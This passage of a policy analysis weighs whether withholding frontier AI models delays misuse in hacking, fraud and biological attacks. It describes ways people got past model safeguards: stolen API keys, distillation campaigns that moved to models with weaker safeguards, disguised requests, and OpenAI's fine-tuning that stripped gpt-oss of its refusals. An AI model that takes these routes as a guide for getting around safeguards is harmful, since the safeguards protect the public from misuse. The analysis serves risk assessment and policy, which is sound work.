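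These keys helped attackers avoid identification, but none of the reported ones gave access to Mythos. A thief who steals an ordinary customer's key normally gets the same models and safeguards as the customer. A vetted customer's key would be worth much more, and Anthropic is phasing such keys out. In the Defense Access tier, they now expire after seven days, and members must stop using them by 15 December.

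At least one group of Russian-speaking criminal hackers tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. After stealing keys from one AI company, they attacked about 30 others in four days. They tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

Buyers in this market often don't get what they pay for. One reseller of cheap Claude access secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their real Claude logins. Like the fraudulent chatbots of 2023, these scams hinder attackers without any effort from AI companies. Attackers can also get past a hosted model's safeguards by disguising what they want.

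### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Companies normally do this with their own models, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing it secretly with Claude since February, through networks of fake accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba soon moved to another.

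A stolen key gives one attacker access to a restricted model until somebody cancels the key. Distillation can help every attacker, because it shortens the time before a commodity model gains the same ability, and the copy doesn't inherit the safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contain little about hacking or biology.

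Restriction seems to have held better here than elsewhere. Anthropic saw no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, explicitly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

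That other model supplied the answers that Z.ai wanted to copy, while Opus mostly graded them. If Anthropic's account is right, its safeguards protected Fable but did not keep the knowledge from Z.ai. Restricting a model can therefore keep others from distilling an ability only if no equally capable rival model offers that ability with weaker protection.

The campaign took place before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The company had described the model's gain at building exploits as unplanned, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign aimed at hacking ability. We can't tell how much of the gain came from copied answers. Anthropic is also accusing a competitor, and China has rejected similar accusations from American intelligence agencies. But if the accusation is true, the measured lag partly reflects leakage, and better protection at all the leading companies might lengthen the lag.

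### Why no hacking case involved Fable or Mythos

In September Anthropic said that only one of its misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026, a distillation case, involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. It didn't identify the case, though Z.ai's distillation attempt fits. The White House had separately accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes. The lack of other cases is good news for Anthropic, but it has at least three possible explanations.

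One explanation is that restriction worked. The hackers who failed to reach an unreleased Claude and the Z.ai staff who gave up on Fable both wanted a restricted ability and didn't get it. These cases are the best evidence for this explanation, because for most attackers we don't know whether they tried. However, Z.ai was building a model, and no reported attacker had to abandon a target for lack of Fable or Mythos.

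Attackers may also not have needed the better models. The ShinyHunters affiliates mostly broke in with stolen credentials, and in one case went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A better model might have saved them an hour. Most of the cases look like this, so lack of need probably explains more of them than restriction does.

Anthropic's records may hide some attempts to use Fable for hacking. When Fable blocks a hacking request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, which may answer, so an attacker who tried Fable first could appear in the records as an Opus user. The restriction would have kept that attacker from using Fable, but the attack might still have gone ahead with the weaker model. A count of attackers who finished the job with Opus after Fable blocked them would show how often this happened and what difference the restriction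 made.

The third explanation is that misuse went unseen. The forum group used Mythos Preview for two weeks before Bloomberg reported it. Anthropic also exempts some organisations from its requirement to keep records of their use, which leaves less to examine if someone steals their access. And its definition of misuse leaves out some hacking. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. If those reports are right, a state has already used a restricted model for hacking, with Anthropic's approval.

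The absence of Fable is also weak evidence because the model was new and was available to the public for only about 66 of the 274 days that Anthropic's report covers. If Anthropic had caught 30 operations spread evenly over the period, only about seven would have fallen on days when Fable was available. If attackers chose Fable for one in ten operations on those days, there would be a 48% chance that none of the seven involved it.

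### Whether defenders used the delay

Software makers clearly used the time. By May, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. In November, Richard Horne of the NCSC said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. His figure for the Linux kernel, more than a thousand in a month, may overstate the number of security flaws, because the kernel's developers list almost any bug fix as a possible security flaw.

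Martin reported in September that software makers had been patching at record rates since June and that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November officials said they had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found, though the Artex attacks had begun by then. The lack of a comparable rise in attacks over the summer fits the supporters' hope that restriction would give defenders time. It also fits the slower adoption that Hughes and colleagues found among criminals, who had little reason to change methods that worked.

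We also can't credit all the fixes to restricted models. Some companies used public ones, and others may have taken security more seriously after the publicity around Mythos. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many organisations outside the programme to check their own code with public models. If so, the announcement helped even defenders who never got access.

The owners of computer systems did less with the time. In its annual report, the NCSC said that even state-linked hackers often got in because owners hadn't promptly installed available patches. Horne blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", such as using systems that their makers no longer supported. A model that finds new flaws doesn't help much with that, because somebody still has to pay to replace the old systems. A joint industry report cited by CyberScoop predicted that organisations would be "overwhelmed" in the near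 term by attackers who can exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

The British government is one owner that used frontier models on its own networks. After officials extended it to live systems, a trial called Project DROMOS, planned for four weeks, found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. Martin reports that the NCSC will spend £70 million on a centre to look for weaknesses across the wider economy. It announced the centre seven months after Glasswing began, about as long as AISI's longest estimate of the lag.

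### Why attackers can put AI to work sooner

Dave Chismon of the NCSC has a good explanation for why finding flaws sped up so much more than removing them from working systems. He starts with security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. An attacker's agent can tell when it has succeeded, because the exploit runs or the malware reports back, so it can keep trying without supervision. A defender's agent often has no such signal. A month without a break-in may mean that the agent improved the network's security, or only that nobody attacked.

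A defender's mistakes can do as much damage as an attack, so somebody also has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon adds that a company's board would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

Chismon's argument doesn't apply equally to all defensive work. A programmer looking for flaws in a copy of Firefox is in nearly the same position as an attacker. Either can run an exploit to see whether it works, and a crash harms nobody. This probably explains why Glasswing's members found so many flaws so quickly. The difficulties Chismon describes begin when a hospital has to install the fix on a machine that patients depend on.

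Commey's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a restriction lasts six months and attackers take an average of six months to find a substitute. A software maker that needs two months on average to protect itself has a 74% chance of doing so before attackers catch up and the restriction ends. A hospital that needs a year has a 26% chance. If the restriction lasted forever, the hospital's chance would rise only to 33%, because attackers would usually find a substitute first. For organisations like the hospital, faster and safer installation is worth more than a longer delay. (The times are invented.)

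The NCSC as a whole is more hopeful than Chismon's argument might suggest. It expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems, can watch everything that happens on them and can change them. Both views can be right if defenders need years of work to use that advantage. Chismon recommends using AI first for tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as summarising reports about new threats, and judging further automation partly by how easily staff could reverse it.

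The NCSC has put £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks. But Chismon says nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on. If open-weight models reach Astra's abilities during 2027, as the NCSC expects, many organisations will probably still be approving and installing patches by hand.

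## Fraud and biological weapons: does the answer carry over?

Most of the evidence so far concerns computer intrusion, where only the best models can break into some well-defended targets. Fraud and biological weapons differ from intrusion in opposite ways. Fraud is constant, each loss is fairly small, and old tools are good enough for most of it. Biological attacks are extremely rare, but a single one could kill a great many people.

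### What limits fraud

Criminals can use AI for fraud without a model from the past six months. A scammer needs a believable story, a way to reach people, someone to keep the conversation going and a way to collect the money. Language models have been able to write the story since at least 2023, when sellers were offering criminals repackaged versions of GPT-3.5. Image models could produce convincing fakes of real people by early 2024, and Sophos has since seen criminals selling voice bots for telephone fraud.

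Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted several scams, including a network of fake dating apps. As in the hacking cases, none of them involved Fable or Mythos. One French-speaking criminal used AI to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards, which gave buyers the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. They also ran a searchable collection of stolen French data, including about 400,000 telecom customers' records with bank details. Personal data is clearly not scarce, but the buyer of a stolen card still has to get money out of it before the bank blocks it, and a better language model doesn't give the buyer more time.

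Suppose a fraud crew contacts 100,000 people a month and 500 reply. Its staff can handle only 200 conversations, one in ten of those people pays, and banks stop half of the payments, so the crew collects ten a month. A model that writes a better opening message may double the replies, but the crew still collects ten payments because its staff can't answer the extra people.

A chatbot that handles all 500 conversations would raise the total to 25. But if the crew's bank accounts can take only 15 payments before the banks close them, the crew collects 15. A frontier model that persuades 12% of the victims instead of 10% then adds nothing. The chatbot still helps the crew, but a commodity model is enough to run it.

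Victims also learn, and people who have heard of cloned voices may call a relative back before sending money. Total scam losses can't show how much AI has added to fraud, because victims rarely know what wrote the messages or whether the scam would have worked without it.

### What a frontier model could add to a scam

The best models could matter more in frauds against a few rich targets. A criminal who wants a company's finance department to pay a false invoice has to learn who approves payments, imitate a supplier and keep the story consistent for weeks. A more reliable agent would make fewer mistakes. If the criminal first breaks into the supplier's email, a frontier model's hacking ability could help with that step.

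An AI agent that could open and run bank accounts under invented names would make payments less of a constraint on fraud. This is plausible, since North Korean groups already use AI to maintain false identities, but no known case shows that it requires a frontier model.

Filters work even less well against fraud than against hacking. A request for a message from a lonely engineer working abroad could be for a scam or a novel, and the provider can't tell which from the request alone. A provider has a better chance of noticing a network of dating apps on its own servers. That is a reason to monitor accounts on ordinary hosted models, but not much of a reason to keep the newest model from the public. A bank that holds a suspicious payment for a day protects the customer whichever model the scammer used.

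### Why well-funded biological programmes failed

Governments with huge budgets have pursued biological weapons, mostly with poor results. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that analysts overrate written instructions and underrate what people learn by working together. She teaches biodefence at George Mason University and interviewed former participants in the Soviet and American programmes.

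In one of her cases, a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to produce a Soviet weapon that an institute in Russia had designed. The plant received detailed instructions and samples, but it took five years to succeed. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant then took three years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

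Some of the missing knowledge belonged to individuals, who may not have known which of their habits mattered. The rest was shared within teams and tends to disappear when a team breaks up. Published training text would presumably contain little of either kind.

Management caused as much trouble as science. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found in *Barriers to bioweapons* that secrecy makes these problems worse by restricting how knowledge spreads inside a programme. Secret programmes also tend to choose people for loyalty. Iraq started with a reasonably strong group of scientists, then replaced them with party loyalists. This resembles the organisational limit in adoption-capacity theory, with the added difficulty that the organisation has to stay hidden.

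The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the main example of a group outside government that tried to use biological weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. From 1990 the cult repeatedly released biological material that it hoped would kill people, but apparently harmed nobody. It did kill people with a chemical weapon, most famously on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

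Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on a study in which researchers interviewed cult members, some on death row. He thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous form of either biological agent it worked with. Even if it had, several other problems would probably have stopped it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, said that making biological weapons takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

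But Bleek blames the failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task. The cult went ahead with its first attacks even though its own tests had shown no effect. A competent adviser would have warned against this, and a future group might get the same warning from a language model, though that would correct only one of many mistakes.

The history is also less reassuring than it first looks. In Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), the political scientist Jacques Hymans criticises Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the subject for never defining success. An army wants a weapon that is predictable and spares its own troops, but someone who only wants to kill many people needs neither quality. In 1979, years before the Soviet programme had a weapon that Ouagrham-Gormley counts as ready, an accidental leak from a Soviet weapons facility might have killed tens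 of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town.

Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme, which produced hundreds of tons of agents, achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as she says. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have protected scientists from interference by Moscow. If so, a large enough programme can be dangerous even when it is badly run. Scientists in a small group would not have that protection from a bad leader.

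The number of attempts may depend partly on how difficult people think biological weapons are to make. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, recounts that al-Qaeda's deputy leader became interested in them because his enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Aum's leader eventually suspected that American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Loud warnings about AI and biological weapons could attract people in the same way, whether or not the models help them.

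### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to consider what others might turn the model into. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version it could, a process it calls malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the attempt, which assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and more than a million dollars for computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

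OpenAI first trained the model to almost never refuse requests, without harming its general ability. It then trained the model on biology questions and on using a web browser more effectively. It compared the resulting model with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals it had also removed, and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and lost on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 overall and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the released version of gpt-oss. OpenAI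 concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give the other models the same malicious training. But an attacker with better data might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The tests were mostly harmless stand-ins for the real work, and none involved a person working in a laboratory.

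OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. Partial filtering may therefore achieve little, though removing the material more thoroughly could work better. This may also apply to Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from its newest model.

The study is a good example of how to estimate marginal risk, but its answer is dated. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. If open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, they have since passed that level too. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks it was given, so an attacker wouldn't need to train the refusals away.

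### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

AI models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions and design problems. With models from mid-2025, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, though this may overstate their ability relative to experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

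Almost 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices lowered the models' performance. An attacker who can leave the work to an agent might therefore do better than one who asks a model questions.

Results for laboratory work have been different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 novices worked without instruction on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

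So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the group with models to succeed and 12% of the other group. At the success rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

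Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits the view that people learn manual work by watching it, and suggests that for some steps the best alternative to a model is a free video.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later found another reason for the failures by analyzing the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original trial had counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen the right materials. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and an approach in their last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, not the 21% that the earlier count implied.

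Much of the bad planning came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Sixty people had requested materials. If good advice had given all of them a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who recognised a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one task, and completing the whole series would still be much harder.

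The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything, hide their work or join the steps into one project. However, a real attacker might have years instead of eight weeks.

### How much protection hands-on skill gives

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices can't tell when a model's instructions are wrong. The trial supports her, since many participants followed bad advice. But that barrier weakens as models make fewer mistakes. Her stronger point is that even correct instructions don't give anyone hands-on skill, or a team that can adapt the work to its own equipment.

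Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people lump very different skills together. Basic manual skills take days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one. Carrying out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and working out why something new has failed takes years. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. If they are right, inexperience delays a determined person by months, which isn't much longer than the lag between models.

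Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also doubt the barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist, apparently Anders Behring Breivik, who managed the difficult chemistry needed for a bomb. By Danzig's account, though, chemistry is much closer to following a recipe than biology is. Breivik's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained one.

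Machines may take over some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with breakdowns, and nobody has shown that a novice could use it for dangerous work. But the person making the request no longer needs the manual skill, much as the man in Addis Ababa didn't need to know how to hack.

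Zhang and colleagues tested novices, as did Hong and colleagues. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, so a trained biologist who lacks a team could gain more than a beginner, but neither study lets us estimate how much more.

### Why the same lag gives different answers

The formula for harm prevented shows how the same six-month lag can be nearly worthless in one case and valuable in another. In the table, a restriction keeps out 60% of attackers for six months. All the numbers are invented, and the loss from a biological attack includes a monetary value for lives lost.

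| Harm | Attempts per year | Success, frontier | Success, commodity | Loss per success | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fraud | 1,000,000 | 1.02% | 1.00% | $2,000 | $120,000 |
| Biological attack, if advice is the main obstacle | 2 | 1.0% | 0.5% | $1 trillion | $3 billion |
| Biological attack, if hands-on skill is the main obstacle | 2 | 0.011% | 0.010% | $1 trillion | $6 million |

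The restriction hardly matters for fraud because the two models are almost equally useful. For biological weapons, in the second row, the restriction prevents $3 billion of harm on average, even with only two attempts a year. The chance that it stops a successful attack during those six months is 0.3%, so a long run without attacks couldn't show whether the restriction was worth having.

In the third row, hands-on barriers cut the benefit by a factor of 500. They make biological weapons less of a danger with either model, so withholding the better one prevents less harm. If Aum Shinrikyo is evidence that biological weapons are hard to make, it is also a reason to expect less from restricting AI.

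These barriers also make a delay less useful. A group that needs three years to learn the laboratory work can start with a commodity model and switch to a better one when it becomes available. A six-month restriction may therefore not delay the group, but it delays a skilled person who lacks only one piece of advice by the full six months.

Restriction can do harm here too, because vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as attackers. If restriction held up medical work worth more than $3 billion, it would do more harm than good even in the second row. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes regulating AI on the basis of worst cases and wants evidence first from observing scientists as they use it. That is sensible if mistakes are small and easy to correct, but it is a weaker argument for publishing weights, since nobody could withdraw them if the observations revealed a danger.

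Six months is also a short time to prepare for an epidemic, because nobody can distribute a new vaccine as quickly as a software maker can send a fix to millions of machines, which takes a day. Most of the benefit in the second row comes from having fewer capable attackers for half a year, and it ends when an equally good open-weight model comes out. To keep the risk down for longer, developers would also have to withhold dangerous biological abilities from open-weight models.

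An attacker with a good model still needs equipment and a place to work, and governments can control those in ways they can't control downloaded software. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends stronger export controls, which force a secret programme to make do with equipment that doesn't fit together. She also wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Inspections can be useful even when inspectors find nothing. In 1990 Aum dismantled its weapons facilities because it wrongly expected a police raid, and didn't resume its biological work until 1992.
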